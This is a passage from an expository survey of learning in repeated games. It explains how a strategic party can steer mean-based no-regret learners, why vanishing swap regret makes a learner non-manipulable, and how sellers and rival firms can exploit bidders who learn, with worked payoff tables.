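If the leader had used the averaging rule, it would have lost only about 360 to the same lies, because later honest observations would have gradually corrected its estimate. Explore-then-commit lets a follower with a small budget do disproportionate damage. A leader who expects a patient follower should therefore keep updating its estimate, even though the follower will then always have some reason to lie.

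Amin and colleagues proved that a seller setting prices can't avoid regret proportional to T against a fully patient buyer. Their proof compares the repeated game with a single sale. Each value the buyer might have gives a record of how often it would buy, and at what prices, if it played its best strategy against the seller's algorithm. In the single sale, the buyer states a value and receives an outcome drawn at random from the record for that value. It can't gain by stating a false value, because it could have played the strategy for that value in the repeated game, and its own strategy was already the best available. A seller facing a fully patient buyer therefore earns no more per round than it could in some single sale where the buyer is honest.

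In any such sale, for some buyer value, the seller earns at least 1/10 less than the buyer would have paid. With a fixed price of 0.50, for example, the seller loses 0.50 if the buyer's value is 1, and 0.49 if the value is 0.49, because the buyer refuses. A lower price reduces the loss from refusals but increases the loss from buyers who would have paid more. Randomizing the price or offering a menu of deals can reduce the largest loss, but never below 1/10. The loss repeats in every round, so total regret is proportional to T.

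The seller could soon get a good estimate of how the buyer's values are distributed by choosing every price at random and ignoring the responses, because the buyer would then have no reason to lie. But once the seller uses the responses to set prices, the buyer has an incentive to lie and changes its behaviour.

The benchmark in this result is demanding because it assumes a seller who already knows the distribution of the buyer's values. The bound is also for the worst case, so a seller with good prior information about the buyer may lose much less. But the No Learning Theorem shows that if the buyer's value is fixed, even such a seller cannot earn more than it would with its best constant price. In contrast, the leader in the game with contributions can gain from learning even when its regret grows in proportion to T.

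### When the better-informed player keeps its advantage

The leaders described so far announce a learning rule, and the follower plans around it. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) considers two players who each choose a learning algorithm, with neither moving first. One player knows which game they are playing, and the other has only partial information. The paper looks for an equilibrium, meaning a pair of algorithms such that neither player could raise its long-run average payoff by switching.

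In the main example, the game is equally likely to be game 1 or game 2. The informed player chooses A or B, and the uninformed player chooses C or D. The informed player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Game 1: C | Game 1: D | Game 2: C | Game 2: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 1 | 16, −32 | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| B | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

The uninformed player's payoffs are the same in both games, so it can't use them to tell the games apart. If it knew the game and could commit to a strategy, it would choose C in game 1, because the informed player always prefers A there, and get 1. In game 2 it would commit to D, the informed player would respond with B, and the uninformed player would get 2. Its average Stackelberg value is therefore 1.5.

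But the informed player gets only 0.1 from that outcome in game 2, and would get 1 if the uninformed player chose C. It can induce that choice by playing A in both games. The uninformed player loses 32 if it plays D against A, so it can't risk D. It plays C instead and gets 1 in either game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no equilibrium gives the uninformed player an average of 1.5, however long the players interact.

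By contrast, every game has an equilibrium in which the informed player gets its own Stackelberg value. In that equilibrium, the informed player plays its best commitment throughout, and the other player uses an algorithm with no swap regret.

As in pricing, the uninformed player may learn the truth without being able to profit from it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues add near-copies of some actions to the example, so that the uninformed player's best response to the informed player's commitment differs between the two games. The uninformed player can then tell which game it is in by seeing which response its algorithm settles on. It still can't get its average Stackelberg value in any equilibrium, because the informed player would behave differently if the uninformed player acted on this knowledge. Evidence from outside the game is worth more to a learner than equally accurate evidence from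 the other player's behaviour. If the uninformed player had outside evidence that became more and more accurate, there would always be an equilibrium in which it got its Stackelberg value.

The theorem proves only that such examples exist, so they may not be common. The uninformed player can fall short even when it starts with very accurate information, but the example then needs more extreme payoffs. If its initial guess about the game is right 95% of the time, the 16s in the table become 304 and the −32s become −608. An uninformed player would probably lose less in games with more moderate payoffs, though the theorem doesn't give a figure for them.

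If both players start out uncertain, neither is guaranteed its Stackelberg value in equilibrium, and the player who knows more at first may not remain the better informed. For example, one player's payoffs might lie between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in another, while the other player's payoffs are the same in both. After one round, the first player knows which game it is in, but the second has learned nothing from its own payoffs.

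## Deceiving a learner that predicts from past play

A learner who responds to another party only has to predict what that party will do next, not work out what it wants. The learner's main evidence is that party's past play. In the guard game, an attacker who relied on this evidence never attacked successfully, because the defender could predict every choice the attacker made. Randomizing prevents exact prediction, but many learners who randomize can still be deceived more slowly. The deceiver builds up a record of play, waits until the learner trusts that record, and then plays differently.

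### How the learner chooses

The attacker in that example used *follow-the-leader*, the rule of playing whichever action would have earned the most so far. (The "leader" is that action, not a player who commits first.) Hartline shows that every rule without randomness has the same flaw. An adversary who can predict the learner's choice can set its payoff to 0 and the payoff of every other action to 1. The learner then earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least 1/2 a round on average.

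*Multiplicative weights* is the best-known remedy. The learner plays each action a with a probability proportional to

(1 + η)^(U(a)/r),

where U(a) is the total that action a would have earned so far, r is the range of possible payoffs, and η is a learning rate. A high η makes the learner react quickly, and a low η makes it steadier. For k actions and T rounds, Hartline sets η at √(ln k / T), which keeps external regret below 2r√(ln k / T) per round. Another remedy gives each action a random head start and then follows the leader. Against an opponent who adapts to what it sees, the learner has to draw new head starts in every round.

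All these rules are *mean-based*, a term that comes from Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*. A learner is mean-based with tolerance κ if it plays an action with probability at most κ whenever that action's total is more than κT below another's. The tolerance has to shrink towards zero as T grows. (Papers usually write γ for it, but γ is the discount factor here.)

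Being mean-based is different from having no regret. Durmann and Kleber (2026) point out in *Mean-based algorithms* that a regret guarantee describes how well the learner has done, while the mean-based property describes what it will do next. Follow-the-leader is mean-based but can have high external regret, while multiplicative weights with a suitable learning rate is mean-based and has no external regret. Durmann and Kleber also found that if a learner sees only the payoffs of the actions it plays, its tolerance after t rounds can't be much smaller than 1/√t, so it needs about 10,000 rounds to act reliably on differences of 0.01.

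Predictability has advantages when every player is a learner. Durmann and Kleber cite a proof that if all players are mean-based, play settles on actions that survive repeated elimination of bad choices. In price competition, this often means prices at or near equilibrium. But a player who isn't merely learning can use this predictability against the others. The learner's next move depends almost entirely on its running totals, and each action the other party takes changes those totals by a known amount, so the other party can treat the totals as a state to steer.

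### Building up a total and using it

Deng and colleagues proved that a deceiver can gain by steering the learner. Their proof uses a game in which the deceiver has two actions and the learner has three. The first number in each cell is the deceiver's payoff.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Deceiver plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

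The deceiver gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the deceiver announces a mix with Bottom more than half the time, the learner responds with Mid and the deceiver loses 2. If the mix has Bottom half the time or less, the learner's best response is Right or Left, and the deceiver averages at most 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner follows the leader. The deceiver plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. The table shows the totals each time either player switches, ignoring a round or two in which the learner must break a tie.

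| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next action | Deceiver's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) | 900 |

While the deceiver plays Top, Left builds up a small lead and Mid falls far behind. When the deceiver switches to Bottom, Mid becomes the learner's best action, but making up its deficit takes 500 rounds. After 50 of those rounds, the learner switches from Left to Right, the only action whose total isn't negative. It plays Right for the next 450 rounds, and the deceiver earns 2 in each of them.

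The deceiver plays Top and Bottom equally often, as it would under its best announced mix, so its gain comes entirely from the order of play.

The learner earns 50 from Left while the deceiver plays Top, loses that 50 after the switch, and then earns nothing from Right. Its final total is 0, which is also the most it could have earned by playing a single action in every round, so it has almost no external regret. It would have earned 450 more by playing Mid in the rounds when it played Right, and swap regret includes this loss.

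The deceiver has to time its switch well, so it needs to know roughly how long the game will last. If it switched to Bottom after only 400 rounds of Top, Mid would catch up by round 800, and the deceiver would lose 2 in each of the last 200 rounds and finish with 320. If it switched after 600 rounds, it would have less time to profit from Bottom and would finish with 680. It also can't easily repeat the trick. With Left's total at −450, bringing the learner back to Left would take another 4,500 rounds of Top, and the deceiver would lose 2 in each of them.

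A learner using multiplicative weights is harder to exploit in a short game. With Hartline's learning rate, it plays Left only 69% of the time after 500 rounds of Top, and the deceiver loses 2 each time the learner plays anything else in those rounds. The same sequence then earns the deceiver about 260 on average instead of 900. Longer games give the learner less protection, because Left's lead grows faster than the learning rate shrinks. Over 100,000 rounds, playing Top for the first half and Bottom for the second earns the deceiver about 0.8 a round. Deng and colleagues proved that in long games the deceiver can earn nearly 1 a round from any mean-based learner, if the learner's tolerance is small and Left's payoff is slightly larger than that tolerance.

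### Deception as a path

Deng and colleagues also describe the deceiver's problem geometrically. The learner's totals for its N actions are the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space, and the point starts at the origin. The space divides into regions according to which action has the highest total, and the learner plays that action throughout the region. Each of the deceiver's actions moves the point in a fixed direction, so the deceiver has to choose a path. Its earnings depend on which actions it uses in which regions.

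Only the differences between totals matter, so we can drop one dimension. If we measure Left and Mid relative to Right, the path in the example runs from (0, 0) to (50, −500), then to (0, −450), and finally to (−450, 0). The first two segments lie in the region where the learner plays Left, and the last lies in the region where it plays Right.

Two observations simplify the search for a good path:

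- Within a region, only the overall mix of actions matters. The deceiver could replace its 500 rounds of Top and 50 of Bottom by 50 repetitions of ten Tops and one Bottom, and it would reach the same point with the same earnings. A learner looking for one abrupt change from Top to Bottom might therefore miss the deception.
- The regions look the same at every scale. A path that is twice as long in every stretch earns twice as much in twice the time, so a plan for 1,000 rounds also works for a million.

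If a deceiver knows only that the learner is mean-based and fixes its sequence in advance, the most it can guarantee is also the best average payoff on any such path. For any positive margin, a single sequence gets within that margin of the best average against every mean-based learner in the long run, so the deceiver doesn't need to know the learner's exact algorithm.

Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best path takes at most N steps, each in a different region, and either starts from the origin or forms a pattern that the deceiver can repeat, possibly on a larger scale each time. They left open how to find this path. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) have since shown in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm always finds a nearly optimal sequence in general games.

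### Games where steering gains nothing

In a constant-sum game, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, a deceiver cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run by steering a learner with no external regret. Such a learner earns at least about as much as it would have by always playing its best response to the overall frequencies of the deceiver's actions. Because the payoffs have a fixed sum, the deceiver earns at most about what it would have earned by announcing those frequencies as a fixed mix.

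The deceiver can still make a small profit while the learner is learning. For a family of learners that includes multiplicative weights, *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs sequences that make the learner's regret at least proportional to the larger of 1/η and ηT. With η near 1/√T, both are about √T, so the deceiver gains on the order of 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 a round. Part of this profit comes while the learner is still abandoning bad actions. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where no action is bad, the profit comes from the learner's delay in responding to changes.

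The deceiver also gains nothing in the long run if a learner with no external regret has only two actions, A and B. Replacing A with B whenever the learner played A would have meant playing B in every round, and external regret already includes that comparison. With three actions, replacing Right with Mid leaves the rounds of Left unchanged, so the result isn't a single fixed action, and the learner can have no external regret even if that replacement would have done better.

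A learner that follows the leader lacks this protection even when it has only two actions, as the attacker does in the guard game. Its rule is deterministic and doesn't guarantee low external regret, although it happened to finish the three-action game with almost none.

Having three or more actions doesn't always make a learner exploitable. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, studied two bidders who compete repeatedly for an item, with the higher bidder winning and paying its own bid. The learner may have many possible bids, but if its value for the item is fixed and publicly known, and it is mean-based with no external regret, a rival can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run. For any sequence of bids the rival might use, some sequence fixed in advance earns the rival nearly as much, and bidding zero is nearly the learner's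 best response to the overall frequencies of the bids in that fixed sequence. The rival could therefore have done about as well by announcing those frequencies.

### Rivals and sellers in auctions

The result changes if the learner's value is private and varies from round to round. Suppose the rival values the item at 1 and the learner wins ties. The rival wants the learner to bid 0, so that it can win with a small positive bid. But the learner could win every time by bidding 1, so it will bid 0 only if the rival bids 0 often enough. The rival must do so in at least half of the rounds if the learner's value is 2, and in at least seven-eighths if it is 8. No single mix of bids suits both values. If the rival bids 0 in only half of the rounds, the learner outbids it whenever the learner's value is 8. Bidding 0 in seven-eighths of the rounds avoids this, but the rival then wins only one-eighth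 of the rounds even when the learner's value is 2.

A rival that changes its mix of bids over time can get much of what it wants against each of the learner's possible values. At first the rival bids cautiously, and the learner bids 0 whatever its value. The rival then bids above 0 more often. The learner eventually starts bidding more when its value is high but keeps bidding 0 when its value is low. In Rubinstein and Zhao's example, the learner's possible values are 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to 2ᵐ. The best fixed mix does well against essentially one of these values, while a changing mix gets a constant fraction of the best result against every one. The advantage of changing the mix therefore grows in proportion to m.

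A seller can do even more, because it sets the rules of the auction. Braverman and colleagues proved that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can take almost all the value of the items it sells. In a small example, the buyer values an item at 0.5 or 1 with equal probability and draws a new value each round. The best fixed prices are 0.5 and 1, and each earns the seller an average of 0.5 a round, while the items are worth an average of 0.75 a round to the buyer.

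The seller instead offers ten possible bids, all very close to 1. The highest bid becomes available in round 1, the next in round 101, the next in round 201, and so on. Each bid wins the item for free in its first 50 rounds and costs about 1 from then on. The buyer keeps separate totals for its two values and chooses the bid with the highest total.

| Buyer's value | Highest bid's total after 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | What the buyer does next |
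|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0 | Switches to the next bid, which is now free |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | Keeps paying about 1 |

When the buyer's value is 0.5, it gets the item for free half the time and pays about 1 the other half, because the bid's past success makes it look profitable, so it pays 0.5 on average, the item's full value. When the buyer's value is 1, paying 1 leaves the total at 50, and each later bid reaches 50 only when its free period ends, so the buyer pays about 1 in all but the first 50 rounds. The seller averages about 0.725 a round and could get closer to 0.75 with more bids and shorter free periods.

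The buyer has no external regret here at either value. Braverman and colleagues' own auction also does not depend on the distribution of the buyer's values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to several mean-based buyers at once.

Braverman and colleagues call their auction "somewhat unnatural" because it relies on buyers who bid more than an item is worth to them. In ordinary first-price auctions, a buyer can rule out such bids from the start. If buyers do so, the seller's best plan is to charge winners their own bids and lower the minimum bid over time. This plan can earn far more than the best fixed price, but in some cases only a tiny fraction of the items' full value.

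It is uncertain how exposed real bidders are. Braverman and colleagues cite research finding that most advertisers' bids on Bing were largely consistent with no-regret learning. That doesn't establish that the advertisers were mean-based. But search engines generally don't publish their formulas for minimum bids, so an advertiser may not know whether the minimum depends on its own past behaviour.

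### A hidden signal in a price

A deceiver can also corrupt the experiments a learner uses to estimate what to do. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2025) studies two firms that set prices without knowing how demand works. Each firm makes its price oscillate slightly at its own frequency. If its profit tends to be higher when the oscillation raises the price, the firm gradually increases its average price. If profit tends to be lower, the firm reduces its average price. The average price is thus a running total of past evidence, much like the totals a mean-based learner keeps.

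A deceptive firm that knows its rival's price oscillation can add the same oscillation to its own price. Whenever the rival tests a higher price, the deceiver's price also rises, so the rival loses fewer customers than if it had raised its price alone. The rival concludes that customers will tolerate higher prices.

In the main example, each unit costs either firm 30 to make, and the firms share 100 customers. If the victim alone raises its price by 1, it loses five sales to the deceiver. When the deceiver copies 79% of the victim's oscillation, the victim infers from its experiments that it would lose only about one. The next table shows where the firms' prices settle, including when the deceiver copies half the oscillation.

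| Share of oscillation copied | Victim's price | Deceiver's price | Victim's profit | Deceiver's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 40.0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 79% | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |

Both firms benefit from the deception if the deceiver aims for a profit between 222 and 889, though their customers pay more. Tang and colleagues call deception "benevolent" when the victim also benefits. If the deceiver aims higher than 889, the victim is worse off than without deception.

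The deceiver doesn't need to know either firm's profit function. It sets a target for its own profit and adjusts the strength of the copied signal until it reaches the target. In this model it can reach any positive target, but higher targets make the process less stable. If the firms' prices start too far from the intended outcome, they may never settle there.

Tang and colleagues identify games in which a copied signal can't change the victim's behaviour, but this duopoly isn't one of them, whatever its customers prefer. They compare the oscillation to a secret key in cryptography, which suggests a more practical defence. A deceiver can't copy a signal it doesn't know, and a copy whose timing is off by a quarter of a cycle has no effect. A firm that varied its experiments unpredictably might therefore be harder to deceive, although Tang and colleagues don't test this. *Deception in Oligopoly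 Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (2025) extends the analysis to markets with any number of firms, and finds that a victim can misjudge how attractive its competitors' products are and set its prices badly as a result.

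## Learning rules that leave nothing to gain from changing play

In the three-action game, the deceiver earned 900 by playing Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times, because the learner kept playing Right when Mid would have given it a higher payoff. A learner with low swap regret can't keep making that mistake. Against such a learner, the deceiver earns no more than its Stackelberg value in the long run, whatever sequence it plays. A learning rule with this property is called *non-manipulable*.

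### Sorting the rounds by the learner's action

Calculating swap regret involves grouping the rounds by the learner's action, then working out what each of its actions would have earned in each group.

| Learner played | Deceiver played | Left would earn | Mid would earn | Right would earn | Swap regret | Deceiver earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (550 rounds) | Top 500 times, Bottom 50 times | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
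| Right (450 rounds) | Bottom 450 times | −450 | 450 | 0 | 450 | 900 |

External regret depends only on the column totals. Mid's total is 0, because the 450 it would have lost in the first group cancels the 450 it would have gained in the second. Swap regret is calculated separately for each group, so it is 450, or 0.45 a round. All of the deceiver's earnings come from the group in which the learner has regret. The same link between regret and earnings holds in every finite game.

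### Why the deceiver can't beat its Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues proved that a learner with vanishing swap regret keeps the deceiver from earning more than its Stackelberg value, V. The proof below follows Hartline's version.

1. Sort the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner randomizes, divide each round among the groups according to the probabilities.
2. For each action b, calculate how often the deceiver played each of its own actions in b's group. These frequencies form a mix, and the deceiver's average payoff in the group is what this mix earns against b.
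3. Suppose b is a best response to the mix. The deceiver could then have announced the mix as a fixed strategy and drawn b in reply, so its average payoff in this group is at most V.
4. Suppose instead that b pays the learner ρ less per round than the best response would. The deceiver's average payoff in the group may then exceed V, but only by Cρ at most, where C is a constant that depends on the game.
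5. Average over the groups, weighting each by its number of rounds. The average of ρ is the learner's swap regret per round, so the deceiver's average payoff is at most V + C × (swap regret per round).

The constant C in the fourth step exists because the most the deceiver can earn against b, when b is within ρ of a best response, can't rise infinitely fast as ρ grows. This maximum is the optimal value of a linear program whose constraints loosen as ρ grows, so it is continuous and piecewise linear in ρ, with finitely many pieces.

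In the three-action game, Right is a best response when the deceiver plays Bottom at least 1/11 of the time but no more than half the time. If the learner tolerates a shortfall of ρ, the deceiver can play Bottom up to (1 + ρ)/2 of the time, which raises its payoff against Right from 0 to 2ρ. So C is 2, and no sequence can earn the deceiver more than twice the learner's swap regret. The Top-then-Bottom sequence reaches this limit, earning the deceiver 900 when the learner's swap regret is 450.

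The theorem also covers a deceiver who adapts to the learner's play. The learner doesn't have to know C or any of the deceiver's payoffs.

### Building a learner with low swap regret

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to build such a learner out of ordinary ones with no external regret. The method uses one ordinary learner for each action, which we can call that action's adviser. In each round:

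1. Every adviser recommends a mix of actions.
2. The learner picks one adviser at random and follows its recommendation. It sets the probabilities so that it consults A's adviser exactly as often as it plays A, and likewise for every other action.
3. Once the payoffs are known, each adviser records what every action would have earned, multiplied by the probability that the learner consulted that adviser.

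Suppose there are two actions, and A's adviser recommends playing A 70% of the time while B's adviser recommends it 60% of the time. If the learner consults A's adviser with probability 2/3, it also plays A with probability 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 2/3. If the payoff in this round is 1 for A and 0 for B, A's adviser records 2/3 for A, and B's adviser records 1/3 for A. Probabilities that match in this way always exist, because the recommendations define a Markov chain and every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution. Hartline calls the method "stationary delegation" for this reason.

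Because the probabilities match, A's adviser is scored on exactly the share of play that goes to A. Its external regret compares its earnings on that share with what any single action would have earned there, and the difference is the gain from replacing A with that action. The advisers' earnings add up to the learner's, so the learner's swap regret is at most the sum of the advisers' external regrets.

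In the three-action game, suppose each adviser follows the leader and recommends its own action until it has some evidence. The learner starts with Left's adviser and, whenever an adviser recommends a different action, switches to that action's adviser. Left's adviser recommends Left for the first 550 rounds, then Right. Right's adviser has no evidence yet, so the learner plays Right once. The deceiver plays Bottom in that round, which gives Right's adviser totals of −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right, so it then recommends Mid. The learner plays Mid for the remaining 449 rounds. The deceiver gains 2 in the round of Right and loses 2 in each round of Mid, so it finishes with −896 instead of 900.

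Advisers that follow the leader have no regret guarantee, so a real version would use a rule like multiplicative weights, which changes the advice more gradually. According to Hartline, well-tuned advisers keep swap regret below 2r√(k ln k / T) per round, where k is the number of actions, T the number of rounds and r the range of payoffs. This is √k times the corresponding bound for external regret. The next table applies the swap-regret bound to the three-action game, where r is 2.

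| Rounds | Swap regret per round, at most | Deceiver's gain per round, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| 10 million | 0.0023 | 0.0046 |

These are worst-case limits, and the deceiver may earn much less. But in a game of 1,000 rounds, the guarantee alone does not rule out the deceiver earning about half of what it earned from a learner that followed the leader.

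### Learners with many actions

The factor of √k matters far more with a million actions than with three. A learner with k actions needs about (log k)/ε² rounds to bring average external regret down to ε, while Blum and Mansour's method needs about (k log k)/ε² rounds to do the same for swap regret. In poker, k can be enormous, because a player's complete plan for a hand counts as a single action in this theory.

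*From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) gives a different construction, in which the number of rounds needed depends far less on the number of actions, N. If a learner can bring external regret down to ε in M rounds, the construction brings swap regret down to ε + 1/d in Mᵈ rounds, for any whole number d. N matters only through M, which grows with log N. However, the number of rounds grows exponentially with d.

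With a million actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the new method reaches a swap regret of 0.6 in about 2 million rounds, ignoring constants, while Blum and Mansour's takes about 38 million. But a swap regret of 0.6 offers hardly any protection. To reach 0.2, Blum and Mansour's method needs about 350 million rounds and the new one needs more than 10²⁴. The new method is mainly useful when there are too many actions for the older one to run.

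Dagan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this dilemma. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed must grow either almost in proportion to N or exponentially in some power of 1/ε. This holds even when the opponent can't react to the learner, because in their proof an adversary draws the payoffs before play begins.

More recent results show that swap regret can also fall slowly for learners whose actions combine many smaller choices, such as routes through a network. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) shows that when actions are made up of d yes-or-no choices, some sequence of payoffs keeps the learner's average swap regret at 1/log⁶T or more, up to a constant, unless the number of rounds T is exponential in a power of d. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*,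 proved that a learner choosing from a general d-dimensional set may need exponentially many rounds in d to reduce its average swap regret even to 1 divided by a polynomial in d.

Learners can do much better when their problem has a simple structure. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) covers a learner who picks a single number and whose loss is a convex function of it, such as a forecaster whose loss is the square of its error. Although this learner has infinitely many actions, its total swap regret grows only as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. When a problem has no such structure, its designer could restrict the learner to a short list of actions. The learner then forgoes whatever the excluded actions would have earned, but the guarantee becomes attainable.

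### Why nothing weaker is enough

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proved that for any learner with high swap regret, there is a game in which a deceiver can exploit it. If a learning rule has a total swap regret of R on some sequence of payoffs, then a deceiver in that game can earn R/2 more than T times its Stackelberg value.

The proof starts with the replacement rule that would have raised the learner's earnings by R. It then constructs a game in which the deceiver's payoff for each pair of actions is half of what the learner would gain there by following that rule. If the deceiver plays a fixed mix, the learner best responds and no replacement would help it, so the deceiver earns at most 0. If the deceiver repeats the sequence that caused the regret, it earns R/2.

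Applying this recipe to Top-then-Bottom, where the learner should have replaced Right with Mid, gives the following game. The first number in each cell is the deceiver's payoff, and the learner's payoffs are unchanged.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver plays Top | 0, 0.1 | 0, −1 | −1/2, 0 |
| Deceiver plays Bottom | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |

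The deceiver's Stackelberg value is still 0, because the learner stops playing Right once Bottom becomes more frequent than Top. By playing Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times, the deceiver earns 1/2 in each of the 450 rounds in which the learner plays Right, or 225 in total.

In two-player games with a finite table of payoffs, a no-regret rule is non-manipulable if and only if it has vanishing swap regret. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) note in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that learners with private information need a stronger condition.

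The converse applies to a rule that must be safe in every game. In the game used in the proof, the deceiver may have as many as 2ᴺ actions, and the payoffs are tailored to one learner's weakness. A learner that plays only one known game may be safe with a weaker guarantee. For example, ordinary no-regret learning is enough in constant-sum games or when the learner has two actions.

### The menu a learner offers

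A deceiver that knows the learning rule can work out the result of each sequence of play and pick the one it likes best. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes the results possible under a rule as a *menu* for the deceiver. Each item on the menu is a table of how often each pair of actions occurs in the long run. Top-then-Bottom leads to Top with Left in 50% of rounds, Bottom with Left in 5% and Bottom with Right in 45%. These frequencies are enough to calculate both players' average payoffs.

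All rules with vanishing swap regret offer the same menu, except in degenerate cases such as when the learner has two identical actions. This menu contains every outcome in which the deceiver plays a fixed mix and the learner best responds, and all averages of such outcomes. Any learner with no external regret must offer at least these outcomes, since a deceiver can always play a fixed mix and wait for the learner to find its best response. A learner with low swap regret therefore gives the deceiver the fewest options that a no-regret learner can give, so no stricter measure of regret would protect it further in these games.

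A shorter menu isn't always better for the learner, because it may leave out an item that both the learner and the deceiver like. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare rules without assuming anything about the deceiver's payoffs. One rule *dominates* another if it gives the learner at least as much in the long run against every possible deceiver, and more against some. A rule is *Pareto-optimal* if no other rule dominates it. They proved that every rule with vanishing swap regret is Pareto-optimal, and that in some games multiplicative weights is not.

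The outcome of Top-then-Bottom illustrates why. A learner with no external regret earns at least its maximin payoff in the long run, which is 0 in this game, and this outcome gives it exactly 0. If the learner removed this outcome from its menu, a deceiver who would have chosen it would have to choose something else, and nothing else on the menu is worse for the learner. Removing the outcome therefore can't hurt the learner, and it helps against some deceivers. The learner can't remove all of its worst outcomes, because every no-regret learner's menu must include certain ones. A no-regret rule is Pareto-optimal if its menu has no others. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that the reverse also holds when the menu has finitely many corners, and they conjecture that it holds in general.

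Pareto-optimality is a modest standard, though. In the three-action game, a learner that always plays Mid is also Pareto-optimal, even though it learns nothing. It loses 1 a round to a deceiver who plays Top, but no other rule does as well against every deceiver who would respond with Bottom. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal rules, including many with no external regret, and the rule that dominates multiplicative weights often doesn't have low swap regret. The result rules out the objection that some other rule would be better than one with low swap regret whatever the deceiver wants, but it doesn't show that low swap regret is the best choice.

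### A game in which protection comes slowly

The deceiver's gain is at most C times the learner's swap regret, but C can be very large. To show this, Hartline designed a game in which the learner's payoffs are nearly equal. The deceiver's payoff is listed first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver plays Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Deceiver plays Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

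The Stackelberg value is 0, because Right is the learner's best response to any mix that includes Up. But the learner loses only 0.01 by playing Left against Up, while the deceiver gains 1, so C is 100.

Suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate suited to payoffs that range up to 1. This rule has low swap regret here, because the learner has only two actions. The deceiver can simply play Up in every round. Right's lead then grows by 0.01 a round, and the learner takes a long time to act on it.

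| Rounds | Deceiver's average payoff | Learner's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| 1 million | 0.083 | 0.0008 |
| 100 million | 0.008 | 0.00008 |

The deceiver's advantage shrinks toward zero, but each tenfold reduction takes about a hundred times as many rounds. This barely hurts the learner, which never loses more than 0.01 a round. The slow rate matters to someone who wants to limit the deceiver's earnings regardless of how little the learner loses, such as a regulator or a company whose software has an objective that leaves out something the company cares about.

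A learner that knew its payoffs never exceeded 0.01 could raise its learning rate to match, and the deceiver's average payoff would fall to 0.008 within 10,000 rounds. This remedy fails if the learner also has an action that can gain or lose a lot, because the learning rate has to allow for the larger range. A designer who knows the deceiver's payoffs fairly well can calculate C in advance and check whether the game will last long enough for the guarantee to be useful.

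### When a learner can do better

Limiting the deceiver's gain does not necessarily maximize the learner's payoff. In the three-action game, the learner earns at most 0.1 a round when the deceiver is held to its Stackelberg value of 0, and 0 when the deception succeeds. In other games, the learner would earn more by letting the other party earn more.

The table shows a version of an example game from *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025). The learner's payoff is listed first.

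| | Opponent plays R | Opponent plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Learner plays B | 7.1, 0 | 2.1, 1 |
| Learner plays C | 7, 3 | 1, 0 |

B always gives the learner a higher payoff than C, so a learner with low swap regret soon stops playing C. The opponent then has no reason to play R, because R earns it nothing against A or B. The opponent plays S throughout, the learner responds with A, and the payoffs are 3 for the learner and 1 for the opponent.

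Suppose instead the learner announces that it will alternate between C and A as long as the opponent alternates between R and S in step. If the opponent departs from this pattern, the learner will switch permanently to a rule with low swap regret. The opponent averages 2 a round by keeping to the pattern, but at most about 1 a round from then on if it departs. So the opponent keeps to the pattern, and the learner averages 5 instead of 3.

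This rule has no external regret, because the best single action against an even split of R and S is B, which would earn 4.6. It does have swap regret of 0.05 a round, because replacing C with B would have earned 0.1 more in half of the rounds. But swap regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, and the opponent plays R only because the learner plays C. The learner could therefore never have collected the extra 0.05, and by accepting this regret it earns 2 more a round.

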